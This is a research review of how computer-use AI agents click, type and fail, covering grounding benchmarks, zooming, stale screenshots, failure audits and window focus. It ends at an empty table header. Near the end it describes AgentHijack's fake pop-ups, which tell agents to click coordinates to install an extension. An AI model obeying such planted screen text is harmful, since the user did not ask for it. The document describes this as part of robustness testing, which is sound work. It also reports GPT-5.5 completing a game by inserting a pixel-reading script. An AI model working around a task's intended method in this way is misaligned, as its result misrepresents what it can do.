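*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test based on professional software. Experts with at least five years' experience recorded their normal work in 23 programs, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel, as well as everyday tasks on Windows, macOS and Linux. A background capture tool let them take a screenshot, draw a box around a control and write the instruction with little interruption to their work. At least two annotators reviewed each example. The test has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot.

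The average target in this test fills 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot, whose screenshots show only part of the screen. Li's team preferred screens larger than 1920 by 1080 and turned display scaling off, which makes controls smaller than they would be on the same monitor at 150% scaling. Turning scaling off also makes physical and logical pixels the same, so this test can't detect a harness that confuses them.

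In the first results, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, found only 18.9% of the targets, and GPT-4o found 0.8%. *AdaGround* (2026) reports a median length of 24 pixels for a target's shorter side. By the formula above, a hit rate of 18.9% on a 24-pixel square would correspond to a standard deviation of about 21 screen pixels.

Poor aim may account for part of this, but the models also had trouble recognising the controls. When Li and colleagues translated the instructions into Chinese, the score of another model, UGround, fell from 16.4% to 7.7%, even though the screenshots and targets were the same and so no harder to hit. OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1% of the text targets but only 4.0% of the icons. Icons may be smaller, but Li and colleagues also point out that many have special meanings in professional programs and rarely appear in the web data used to train models. A model trained extensively on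 websites may therefore not know which icon to click in a circuit-design program.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. *GUI-Spotlight* (October 2025) reached 52.8% by narrowing its focus over several rounds, and *AdaZoom-GUI* (March 2026) lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 72.7%. The highest score in *MHVF*'s comparison (October 2026) is 87.9%, for GPT-5.5 with a method that crops the screenshot in stages. That system still misses about one target in eight. The comparison takes each score from its original source, so the test conditions differ.

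OSWorld-G, another grounding test, focuses on desktop interaction. *One Forward Beats Two* (2026) reports the test's results separately for matching text, recognising elements, understanding layout and fine manipulation. In the version that *AdaGround* uses, 54 of the 564 instructions describe something that isn't on the screen, so the model should decline to give a location. If the test counts those instructions, a model that always answers with coordinates can score at most 90.4%. In a real task, such a model would click on something unrelated.

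A high grounding score doesn't guarantee correct clicks in a full task. In a grounding test, the instruction describes the target, whereas an agent doing a full task has to decide for itself what to click next. The tests also don't check the type of click. As Pillai and colleagues note, an agent can pick the right point but confuse a right-click with a left-click. But an agent in a full task can also notice a miss and try again, which a test on a single screenshot doesn't allow.

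### Are desktop targets smaller than web targets?

The median target on ScreenSpot-v2 is 85 pixels along its shorter side, compared with 24 on ScreenSpot-Pro. With an error of 6 screen pixels, the formula gives a hit rate of nearly 100% for an 85-pixel square and 91% for a 24-pixel square.

Models find larger targets more often. The model in *GroundAnything* (2026) scores 95.6% on ScreenSpot-v2, 81.2% on OSWorld-G and 76.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) presents SPARK, a method that inspects parts of the screen more closely before answering. With Qwen3-VL, SPARK scores 94.3% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 68.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

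These gaps don't isolate the difference between web and desktop. ScreenSpot-v2 includes phone and desktop screens as well as websites, and these totals don't separate them. ScreenSpot-Pro consists mostly of expert programs with crowded toolbars, shown at high resolution without display scaling. A mail program or file manager on an ordinary laptop may be much closer to a web page.

The effect of size is clearer within a single test. Li and colleagues sorted the targets in ScreenSpot-v2 by their size relative to the image, and all four models they tested became less accurate as the targets got smaller. An agent that works from screenshots should therefore also struggle with a tiny control on a crowded web page. Many browser agents avoid this problem only because the harness finds the control for them, as when the model in one of OpenAI's examples refers to a button by name.

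### Zooming in and other remedies

Anthropic advises developers to correct the scaling first. It says that shrinking screenshots properly before sending them improves accuracy more than almost any other change, though it gives no figure. After that, the remedy with the best evidence is to give the model a zoomed-in view of part of the screen.

Cropping helps, provided the crop contains the icon, because the harness doesn't have to shrink a small area as much. For example, it can send a 1280 by 720 pixel area of a 4K screenshot at full resolution. A 2-pixel error in that image is then also 2 pixels on the screen, and the calculated hit rate for a 16-pixel icon rises from 67% to over 99%.

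Li and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the crop, all with OS-Atlas-7B, which scored 18.9% when run once on the whole screenshot. Cutting the screenshot into quarters and continuing with the quarter that contained the model's guess raised the score to 31.0%. Cropping once around the first guess and running the model again on the crop raised it to 40.2% with a crop of 1024 by 1024 pixels, but only to 25.1% with one of 512 by 512. A small crop leaves out surroundings that help to identify the control.

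A second look at a cropped screenshot can't correct a first guess that is too far off. In the example of deleting a file, the first guess was so far from the button that the crop led the model to a tab in a background code editor. To avoid this, the team first had GPT-4o name likely areas of the screen and neighbouring controls, since a "new" button, for example, is often near "delete". OS-Atlas-7B then searched those areas. This raised the score to 48.1% although GPT-4o could locate almost none of the targets by itself, so knowing where a button is likely to be is evidently a different skill from giving its exact coordinates.

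Newer methods show similar gains with stronger models. SPARK raised Qwen3-VL's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 54.8% to 68.7%, and the older Qwen2.5-VL's from 27.3% to 52.5%. The gains were especially large for icons. With SPARK, Qwen3-VL found 67.9% of the icons in office programs, up from 35.8%, and 40.6% of those in engineering and design programs, up from 14.1%.

Zooming in helps most on large screens with small controls. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) reports its largest gains on ScreenSpot-Pro, where zooming helped slightly more with icons than with text, and its smallest on ScreenSpot-v2. Zooming in unnecessarily can reduce accuracy. On ScreenSpot-v2, *AdaZoom-GUI* was correct 94.5% of the time when it zoomed in only where necessary and 91.6% when it always zoomed in. Zooming in on a low-resolution screenshot reveals little extra detail, and cropping can remove useful context.

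A zoom tool can help an agent read the screen without making its clicks more precise. Anthropic's tool lets Claude request part of the screen at full resolution, which helps it read a label or recognise an icon, but Claude still has to give its coordinates on the scale of the full screenshot. The coordinates would be finer if Claude were asked for a location within the crop.

Training can also improve grounding without a second pass over a crop of the screenshot. *GroundAnything* raised its underlying model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 65.3% to 76.0%, and its score on icons in engineering and design programs from 48.4% to 71.9%. *One Forward Beats Two* replaced the second pass with information from the model's inner layers. Its model, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 66.2% on the full benchmark, more than three times the best single-pass score in the original tests.

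Anthropic found no consistent improvement from splitting screenshots into fixed tiles, drawing a grid of coordinates over them or using different resizing algorithms. Cropping around the first guess did help, possibly because the crop usually keeps the neighbouring controls, whereas a fixed tile can cut through a toolbar.

Developers can also make the controls themselves larger, by zooming in the browser or changing the display settings, or have the agent use the keyboard. These measures are sensible in practice, but in a benchmark they remove some of the difficulty, so scores with and without them are not comparable.

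### When the screen changes before the click

A click can miss even when the model gives the right coordinates for the screenshot, because the screen may have changed since it was taken. The model may need several seconds to answer, and in that time a page can finish loading and push a button down, or a message can appear on top of it. The screenshot may even be out of date when the model receives it. Pillai and colleagues explain that the model, the remote connection, the program's drawing of its window and the screen capture are not synchronized.

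Task 052 of OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can click a target that moves after the screenshot is taken. The agent has to open the booking page for the hotel Le Meurice on the travel site TravelHub and select the Deluxe Suite. A pop-up with a discount offer covers the search results and keeps moving across the screen. The agent clicks where the close button was in the screenshot, but the pop-up has already moved. In three successive screenshots from XLANG Lab, the pop-up appears at the upper right, the lower left and the middle right, and the agent remarks that it keeps reappearing.

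The size of the error depends on how fast the target moves and how much time passes between the screenshot and the click. If a pop-up moved at 50 pixels per second and the model took 5 seconds to answer, the close button would have moved 250 pixels by the time of the click. Better grounding wouldn't help, because the coordinates were correct for the screenshot. Zooming in first would increase the error by adding another delay. OSWorld 2.0's harness pauses for three seconds after each action, which gives slow programs time to react before the next screenshot but doesn't shorten the delay between that screenshot and the next click.

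In XLANG Lab's review of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and went on to the checkout. An agent can be lucky with its timing or find another route to the booking page. The lab's argument is therefore too strong as a claim about whether agents can complete the task. It argues that more reasoning can't solve this problem as long as agents work from separate screenshots, and that an agent would need to watch the screen continuously.

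Only six of the benchmark's 108 tasks involve a continuously changing screen, so the scores on them are rough. GPT-5.5 completed three, Opus 4.7 two and Sonnet 4.6 none. GPT-5.5 completed one of its three, a browser game, by inserting a script that read the game's pixels and produced the key presses. That success does not show that the model could react to screenshots in time.

Outdated clicks also happen on the web, as the travel site shows, but a browser harness has a remedy that is harder to provide on a desktop. In a sample program from OpenAI, the harness looks up a control's current position immediately before clicking. If the model's coordinates no longer fall inside the control, the harness does not click and instead reports an error that the agent can act on. A desktop harness could do the same with the accessibility tree, provided the application lists its controls correctly.

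### Sending several actions at once

Waiting for the model after every click is slow and expensive, so newer harnesses accept several actions in one reply, as the original OSWorld harness does. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the model clicks a search field at (405, 157) and types "penguin" in the same reply. This saves a turn, but the model sends the text before it can check whether the click reached the field.

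Anthropic tells developers to stop a batch of actions at the first one that fails. This catches a click that falls outside the screen, for example because of a scaling error, but not an ordinary misclick. The mouse moved and clicked as requested, so the harness reports success and continues the batch.

The risk of a miss grows with the number of clicks in a batch. If errors are independent, five clicks with a 99% hit rate all land 95% of the time. At the 67% calculated for a small icon, all five land only 13% of the time. Later clicks may also be out of date, because the model chose their coordinates before earlier clicks opened a menu or moved the page. Anthropic therefore recommends batches for actions that don't depend on one another's visible results, such as filling in several fields of a form. It advises against them when the agent is exploring an unfamiliar program or recovering from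 an error.

The screenshot at the end of a batch may not show which action went wrong. Pillai and colleagues tested how well models can work out what happened between screenshots. When models saw the screen shortly before and after a single action, the best F1 scores were 0.96 for clicks and 0.76 for drags. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of actions a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. Putting three screenshots from one recording in the right order was harder, and the best model succeeded in 65.1% of cases. An agent can face a similar problem after a long batch.

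On OSWorld 2.0, however, batching actions raised completion rates. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of the tasks with single actions, averaging 190.5 turns per task, and 20.6% with batches, averaging 103. Opus 4.7 rose from 13.9% to 18.2% as its average fell from 318.4 turns to 160.7, though its partial score hardly changed. Batching also let both models do more within the 500-turn limit. For these two models, the benefit of batching outweighed any harm from unchecked actions, but the scores don't measure how many clicks missed.

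## How often misclicks decide a task

A missed click does little harm if the agent notices it and tries again. It decides the task only when the agent carries on as if the click had landed, or keeps missing until it runs out of steps. The final score doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers have to examine the agent's steps.

### Labels for every step

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA designed OSWorld-Pro for this kind of examination and published it in September 2026. Its 305 tasks contain 2,814 subgoals, such as creating a workbook or inserting a chart, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones. A language model drafted the subgoals and people corrected them.

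Annotators then went through recorded runs, which averaged 55 steps. For each step, they noted which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was achievable, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A reviewer labelled the same run without seeing the annotator's answers, then compared the two sets. One task could take 20 hours, and the whole benchmark has 67,264 labels. Clicks of all kinds made up about 60% of the actions in these runs, and keyboard input about 31%.

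Human labelling on this scale is too expensive to repeat for every new model, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol label the runs of 14 models. Its labels match human labels less closely on progress than on completion. For nine of the 14 models, the table shows how often each type of step advanced a subgoal, leaving out steps that had no subgoal or an unachievable one. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent completed every achievable subgoal.

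| Model | Clicks | Dragging and moving | Keyboard | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.0% | 44.9% | 93.0% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 76.8% | 73.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 72.4% | 53.9% | 76.6% | 55.1% |
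| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7% | 51.6% | 79.3% | 32.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 28.9% |

These percentages measure how often steps made progress, not how often clicks hit their targets. Under the labelling rules, a step counts as progress only if it visibly moves the subgoal forward. Opening the wrong menu while looking for an option doesn't count, even if the agent hit the menu it aimed at, and neither does a click that only rechecks finished work. One step can also contain several actions, so a step with a missed click may still count as progress because a keystroke in it helped. The 92.5% for Opus 4.8 therefore doesn't mean that it missed 7.5% of its clicks, and MiniMax M3 probably didn't miss 61%.

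Even so, the figures for MiniMax M3 suggest poor aim. Its keyboard steps advanced a subgoal more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its clicks did so less than half as often as Sol's. Poor planning would presumably have hurt both. Wang and colleagues also looked at its runs and found that it often clicked at the wrong coordinates, for instance missing the close button on a window. They rarely saw such errors from Claude or GPT-5.6. MiniMax M3 took an average of 21.2 steps per completed subgoal, compared with 4.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

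Among stronger models, better pointer control made little difference to the result. Opus 4.8's drags and pointer moves advanced a subgoal 74.3% of the time, up from 41.0% for Opus 4.7, and its clicks improved too, but its task completion rate rose by only one percentage point. Drags may be too rare to matter much, since pointer moves made up only 2.3% of the actions in the runs that people labelled. Good clicking isn't enough to complete tasks either. Qwen 3.8 27B's clicks were about as productive as Gemini 3.8 Flash's, yet it completed 32.1% of the tasks, compared with 59.0% for Gemini.

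### The first mistake in a failed run

In an audit published in July 2026, Dong and colleagues looked for the causes of failure in 150 public runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Of the runs, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from web benchmarks, including VisualWebArena. The OSWorld-Verified runs came from three agents and covered a range of applications, while the web runs came from a mix of agents.

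GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed every run, including the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots, and judged whether the agent had really failed. If it had, they named the earliest mistake that caused the failure. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. Where the two groups agreed, their label took precedence, and a majority vote settled the rest. The remaining 46 runs kept the label both models had given.

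The audit found that 23 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. The agent had done the task in 16 of these runs, and the task itself was broken in the other seven. For example, one OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Another five runs remained unclear.

The share of wrong verdicts was 17.5% for OSWorld and 13.0% for VisualWebArena, but the 95% confidence intervals (about 10% to 29% and 5% to 32%) overlap too much to tell which benchmark is more reliable. The reviewers also disagreed about how often verdicts were wrong, with estimates on the 104 runs they all reviewed ranging from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups.

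In the other 122 runs the agent really had failed, for these reasons:

| Earliest decisive mistake | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeating an action that changed nothing | 36 |
| Going round in circles without finding another plan | 20 |
| Departing from the instruction | 18 |
| Grounding: wrong coordinates or wrong control | 9 |
| Stopping too early | 8 |
| Using a tool or command wrongly | 6 |
| Relying on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 |
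| Checking the result badly or not at all | 4 |
| Losing earlier information | 2 |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 |

Grounding errors caused 7.4% of the real failures, with a confidence interval of about 4% to 13%. The audit found more than twice as many wrong verdicts as grounding errors. The main paper and its appendices don't split the diagnoses by benchmark, so it's unclear whether grounding errors were more common on the desktop. The desktop share could well be higher than 7.4%, because most of the runs came from the web, where the harness may have located the controls for the agent.

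*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied only desktop runs. It traced 204 failed OSWorld runs back to the first step that introduced the error behind the failure. In 110 runs the agent had reasoned badly or lost control of the task, and in 36 it had misread the screen. In 25 it knew what it wanted to do but acted on the wrong target or used the mouse or keyboard wrongly. In 21 of those 25, or about 10% of all the failures, it used the wrong coordinates or element.

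The share of failures caused by misclicks depends heavily on the model. Wrong coordinates or elements caused 8 of 144 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (6%), 6 of 30 by Gemini 2.5 Pro (20%) and 7 of 30 by Qwen 3.5 (23%). Sonnet 4.5 completed 203 of the benchmark's 361 tasks on its first attempt, so these errors decided only about 2% of all tasks. The samples of 30 are too small to rank Gemini against Qwen, but misclicks caused a clearly larger share of failures for both models than for Sonnet.

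Two annotators labelled each run before discussing it and chose the same detailed cause 85.8% of the time. That is high for a list of 30 possible causes, but both could see a language model's proposed diagnosis, which may have made them agree more often.

Correcting the first mistake often isn't enough to save the run. Zhang and colleagues restarted Sonnet 4.5's failed runs one step before the mistake and gave the agent the human diagnosis. It avoided the original mistake in 75 of 144 runs but made a new critical one in 46 of those. It completed 32% of the tasks, compared with 14% when it received only the history of the earlier attempt. An agent that never misclicked would therefore probably complete fewer additional tasks than the number of failures that began with a misclick.

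Other studies classify failures differently. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes 11.9% of failures to visual grounding errors and 37% to gaps in knowledge and planning. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) examines 80 failed runs in which GPT-5.4 used the graphical interface, and attributes 38.7% to trouble navigating the interface or finding controls. That category is much broader than misclicks because it includes runs in which the agent never discovered which control it needed.

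### Repeated actions that began as misclicks

The largest group in Dong and colleagues' audit may contain some misclicks, because a click on an empty part of a window is usually a no-op, an action that leaves the state of the computer unchanged. If the agent then keeps clicking the same spot, the misclick was its first mistake, but the run failed because the agent didn't detect it.

The audit attributes an unsuccessful run to the earliest failure that made it unsuccessful. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about how to apply this rule to a run with a single miss that the agent could easily have corrected, because such a miss doesn't by itself make a run unsuccessful. The two language models often disagreed in their diagnoses of the cause. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.71 on verdicts but only 0.41 on diagnoses.

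Misclicks account for between 9 (7%) and 45 (37%) of the 122 failures, depending on how many of the 36 repeated actions began as misclicks. The one case that Dong and colleagues describe doesn't look like a misclick, because the agent apparently hit the button but clicking it didn't help. On WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

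Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, offer better evidence of where such loops start. Their benchmark has 2,910 short browser tasks, each built around one type of control, such as a date picker or a slider. Of the 8,864 failed runs they examined, 55.8% ended in a loop of repeated actions. Loops were common whatever had gone wrong first, ending roughly 48% to 67% of the runs for each cause. The researchers conclude that a loop is a symptom of an agent being stuck and gives little indication of what stopped it.

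Two methods of classifying the causes of failure gave different shares for wrong targets. A program that relied partly on the type of control attributed 11.2% of failures to a wrong target, while a language model that read 2,752 failed runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attributed 31.6%. Applying these shares to the 36 runs in the audit would add between 4 and 11 misclicks, bringing the total to between 11% and 17% of real failures. This is a rough guess, because the tasks and agents differ and a wrong target can also result from deliberately clicking the wrong one of two similar tables. But it suggests that unnoticed misclicks explain a minority of the repeated actions.

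### How small error rates add up

An error that is rare at each step can still decide many long tasks. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability e and the agent repairs a share r of its errors. Each step then leaves an unrepaired error with probability e(1 − r). If one unrepaired error is enough to fail the task, and the steps are independent, the probability of success over n steps is:

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

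Runs on the original OSWorld average about 30 steps. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls when it made one per turn. The formula gives these success rates for the two lengths:

| Error rate per step | 30 steps, no repair | 30 steps, 80% repaired | 318 steps, no repair | 318 steps, 80% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | 97% | 20% | 73% |
| 2% | 55% | 89% | 0.2% | 28% |
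| 5% | 21% | 74% | under 0.1% | 4% |

An agent with a 2% error rate that never repaired its errors would complete more than half of the shorter tasks but almost none of the longer ones. To complete half of the 318-step tasks, it could leave at most about one error unrepaired in every 460 steps.

An average error rate alone can't predict success on long tasks, because success also depends heavily on whether errors are independent across steps. Errors may instead cluster in tasks with small icons or unfamiliar programs. Suppose half of the tasks have no errors and the other half have a 4% error rate per step. The average is still 2%, but without repair the agent would complete 65% of the 30-step tasks instead of 55%, and 50% of the 318-step tasks instead of 0.2%.

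Errors also become harder to undo as a run continues. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 1,216 situations in which a run had already gone wrong. It replayed the mistake and let the agent take over immediately or after one, three or five more steps. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately and 33.5% when it took over after five more steps. For OpenCUA-32B, success fell from 45.5% to 25.9%. These figures understate how often agents repair the first error, because an agent may fix it and then fail for another reason.

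Agents also have to notice the error. Qwen3-VL-Plus recognised that something was wrong in 65.4% of the cases and GUI-Owl-7B in only 5.9%. Bu and colleagues also found that agents recovered more easily from low-level execution errors than from bad plans or a mistaken view of their progress. Misclicks are probably among the easier errors to repair, which helps explain why they seldom appear as the cause of a failure even if they are common during runs.

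Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, which at about 30 steps per task implies an unrepaired error rate of roughly 0.6% per step. On OSWorld 2.0 it averaged 190.5 steps when it took one action at a time, and at the same error rate it would complete about 32% of the tasks. It actually completed 18.5%, which implies an error rate of roughly 0.9% per step. Longer tasks could therefore explain much of the drop between the two benchmarks, but apparently not all of it. These rates include every kind of unrepaired error, so if the formula is roughly right, Opus 4.8 makes an unrepaired misclick less than once in a hundred steps.

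### Is basic control still an obstacle?

XLANG Lab's OSWorld 2.0 paper argues that failures on the benchmark "are not about basic GUI control or coding". In its reading of the runs, agents carry out individual actions well but lose track of the overall task. They forget constraints, miss messages that arrive while they are working, guess when they should ask the user, and submit work without checking it.

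The other evidence mostly supports this view for the strongest models. Dong and colleagues' audit found far more planning and checking errors than grounding errors, and Zhang and colleagues labeled far more of Sonnet 4.5's errors as reasoning errors than as grounding errors. On OSWorld-Pro, Opus 4.8's better dragging barely increased the number of tasks it completed.

XLANG Lab also reports that every model spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from errors or repairing them. The lab attributes this to neglect, which is more likely than the agents having made few errors, given how many tasks they left unfinished.

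The claim is too broad for weaker models. MiniMax M3 scored zero on 45% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, which the lab connects with the model's habit of switching between code and the graphical interface. Its results on OSWorld-Pro suggest that misclicks may have caused some of this switching, since an agent that can't hit the right button has good reason to try another method.

One of the five recurring types of failure in the lab's own analysis is also a failure of control, in which the agent clicks after the screen has changed, as with the moving pop-up on the hotel site. Only 11.1% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were also easy for the agents. The lab attributes this to tasks that need quick reactions or a careful visual check. Because these tasks are short, losing track over hundreds of steps is a less likely explanation.

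Dragging remains difficult for agents even in a browser. In ComponentBench, the agents failed over 40% of attempts on nine types of control that take a person no more than two actions. The average success rate was 24.4% for resizing table columns, 38.3% for moving the divider between two panes and 39.9% for sliders with two handles. With sliders, the agents usually found the right control but couldn't drag it to the right value. A count of misclicks would leave out these failures, although they are plainly failures of basic control. The harness drew no visible mouse pointer, which may have made dragging harder than it would be on an ordinary screen.

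Agents can also avoid the pointer. Clicks made up only 27.4% of the actions XLANG Lab counted on OSWorld 2.0, and terminal commands made up 24.7%. Agents often found a way to work without clicking, which may partly explain why misclicks caused few of the failures.

In ComponentBench, Guan and colleagues also ran the same models on the same tasks in the same harness, first with an accessibility tree whose elements the agent could select by number, and then with only screenshots and coordinates. Without the tree, GPT-5 mini's success rate fell from 83.1% to 48.9%, while GPT-5.4's rose slightly, from 81.5% to 83.8%. On moderately cluttered pages, GPT-5.4 also did worse with coordinates, completing 72.6% of the tasks compared with 82.3% with the tree. On the full set of tasks, a browser test with numbered elements would place GPT-5 mini just ahead of GPT-5.4, although it trails by 35 points when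 both have to click at coordinates.

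## Window focus and where keystrokes go

Keystrokes go to whichever window has focus, so an agent that is mistaken about the focus can type the right text into the wrong program. This is harder to spot in a log of the run than a misclick, because keystrokes have no coordinates to show where they landed.

### How a desktop routes input

Open windows are stacked from front to back, and a mouse click goes to the frontmost window under the pointer. Only one window is active at a time, and one control inside it, such as a text field or a spreadsheet cell, has the focus. Keystrokes go to that control wherever the pointer is. If a word processor is active while the pointer rests on a mail program, typing changes the document.

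Windows, macOS and the standard Ubuntu desktop use click-to-focus. Clicking a window brings it to the front and makes it active, and clicking a text field puts the text cursor there. Tab usually moves the focus to the next control, and Alt+Tab moves it to another window on Windows and Ubuntu. Some Linux desktops also offer a setting in which the focus follows the pointer without bringing the window forward, so the frontmost window isn't always the active one.

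A modal dialog blocks the rest of its application until someone answers it. While a "Save changes?" dialog is open, clicks on the document behind it have no effect and keystrokes go to the dialog. Enter usually presses the dialog's default button, so an agent that types a line and presses Enter can accept the dialog without reading it. Other applications keep working, so the agent can switch to one and later return to a program that seems frozen.

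A program such as a chat app or an updater can open a window in front of the others and take focus without being asked, so the next keystrokes go there. A person usually notices after a few characters, but an agent that sends a whole paragraph in one command doesn't see the screen again until all of it has been typed. A password meant for a login box can also end up in a chat message this way.

A screenshot may show focus only as a slightly darker title bar or an outline around a field, because the blinking text cursor can be invisible when the harness captures the screen.

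### What browser tests include

VisualWebArena's harness selects the field before it types, whereas PyAutoGUI, the library behind OSWorld's actions, types wherever the focus is. PyAutoGUI's typing command finishes normally whether the text went to the right field, another program or nowhere.

Browser tests contain some of the same difficulties. Many websites show dialogs, such as cookie notices, that block the page until the user responds. But the dialog is part of the page, so its buttons normally appear in the list of elements that the harness gives the agent. Browser tasks can also involve several tabs, and an agent can lose track of which one it is in. VisualWebArena's agents open web addresses with a command, so they never have to put the cursor in the address bar. On a desktop, text meant for the page can also end up in the address bar.

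An agent with access to the page's structure can still fail when the interface is disturbed. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark that adds disturbances to interfaces on several platforms, visual noise lowered the success rate of Browser-Use, an open-source browser agent, by a relative 41.4%. The relative drop was 6.6% for Claude Computer Use, which works with coordinates. These agents differ in much more than their access to the page, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap.

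### Typing into the wrong window

If an agent starts a program and types before the program's window has opened, the text can go to the previous window, which is still active. Text can also go to the wrong place after a misclick, as in the OSWorld spreadsheet run where a city's name probably went into the header row.

An extra window makes such errors more likely. In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) opened an unrelated program beside the one the task required, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B sometimes acted in the wrong window.

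### Pasting back into the source

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks on Windows, most of which involve several programs, describes a run in which the agent had to move data from Excel to Word. The agent copied the data but had trouble switching applications. Excel was still active when it pasted, so the data went back into the spreadsheet.

Ctrl+C and Ctrl+V act on the active window, and neither specifies a file or program. If the source window is still active when the agent pastes, both shortcuts work correctly, and a log of the keystrokes alone would look the same as one from a successful transfer. The damage depends on which cells are selected. If the original cells are still selected, pasting over them changes nothing visible, and the agent may not notice the mistake. If the selection has moved, the paste can overwrite other data in the source.

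Li and colleagues attribute the failure to "unstable window focus management", because the model did not confirm which window was active before it used the clipboard. The window switch had already failed by then, and a check would have caught it. They present this as an example and don't report how often it happened.

### Shortcuts that another program takes

A key combination can do different things depending on which program receives it. Ctrl+S saves the document in a word processor, but in Chrome it opens a dialog for saving the web page. If the agent presses it while Chrome is active, the document stays unsaved and the dialog receives whatever the agent types next.

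This ambiguity affected the design of a harness by the openJiuwen team at Huawei. The harness counts the edits in each window and, after six edits, reminds the agent to save. According to *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), the harness never presses the save shortcut itself because the shortcut's effect varies between applications and dialogs.

The operating system also handles some key combinations itself, so the active program never receives them. Sun's team uses two of these to disturb agents, Win+D, which minimises every window, and Win+L, which locks the screen.

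### Clicking behind a dialog

An agent can also turn to the keyboard because its clicks have stopped working. In *A11y-Compressor*, Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026) followed one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, through an OSWorld task on a flight-booking page. A privacy dialog covered the page, and the agent had to deal with it before filling in the form. The researchers changed only the format in which the agent received the screen.

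With a plain screenshot, the agent recognised the dialog but clicked at the wrong coordinates until it ran out of steps. With the accessibility tree, it tried to use the controls behind the dialog. The tree listed those controls alongside the dialog's own and didn't indicate that they were blocked.

One run used LineRetriever, a method in which a smaller language model picks out the lines of the tree that seem relevant to the task. Its selection left the agent unaware of the dialog. The agent clicked on the departure airport field at (402, 229), but the dialog blocked the click. The agent then tried to reach the field with the keyboard, but its keystrokes moved the focus to the browser's address bar and reloaded the page, which happened to close the dialog.

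A focus error had therefore led the agent to remove an obstacle it didn't know about. A screenshot taken afterwards would show a usable booking page and no sign of the mistake. The whole run took place inside Chrome, so the risk came from the desktop harness, which let keystrokes leave the page, not from having several applications open.

### When the text changes on the way

Text sent to the right window can still arrive altered. People who write Chinese on an ordinary keyboard use an input method editor, software that reads Latin letters as pinyin (the romanised spelling of Chinese) and replaces them with Chinese characters. PyAutoGUI imitates individual key presses, so this software processes its text as if a person were typing.

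Li and colleagues show two WindowsWorld tasks with this problem. In one, the agent had to open a workbook with a Chinese filename. In the other, it had to write a Python program that read files, and parts of the code came out in Chinese. They report that the input software also accidentally triggered system shortcuts, which led to errors in opening files.

The problem isn't limited to Chinese. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents work, includes a test that sends fixed commands straight to the virtual machine and compares them with the keyboard events it receives. No model takes part, so any difference must come from the software in between. The test found these errors in a setup that used PyAutoGUI over a remote connection:

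| Requested input | What arrived | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The character < | The character > | Wrong key mapping |
| Text with accents | The text without the accented letters | Letters missing from the key map |
| The name of a shell variable | The file path stored in the variable | The command shell interpreted the text |
| Keypad Enter or the Menu key | Nothing | Missing key name |

A spreadsheet formula meant to test for A1<5 would instead test for A1>5, and "résumé.docx" would become "rsum.docx". Either error could fail a task even if the model made no mistake. The benchmark's developers corrected these errors in their own system. Some browser harnesses insert text directly into a field, which bypasses the simulated keyboard and avoids most of these problems.

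### AgentHijack

The cases above show how focus errors happen but not how much they hurt performance. AgentHijack, which Sun's team presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides the most detailed measurements of what happens when something disturbs an agent's windows. It applies each of nine disturbances to OSWorld's 369 tasks, for 3,321 tasks in all.

Four of the nine concern windows and focus. To create overlapping windows, the benchmark opens an unrelated program, by default VS Code, before the agent starts. To minimise applications, it presses Win+D at the third step. To simulate an accidental touch, it clicks a random button at the third step, which may open an unwanted menu.

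The pop-ups work differently because the benchmark draws them on the screenshot, and no such window exists on the computer. They therefore can't take the focus, and an agent that clicks a pop-up's "OK" button clicks whatever lies underneath. By default, a pop-up measures up to 960 by 540 pixels (a quarter of the screen), may cover buttons, and contains an instruction to click at certain coordinates to install an extension.

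The other five disturbances change the resolution, scatter marks over the screen, add a subtitle, cut the network connection and lock the screen. Agents received only screenshots. The table shows the share of tasks they completed.

| Model | Undisturbed | Overlapping windows | Minimised applications | Pop-ups | Accidental touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
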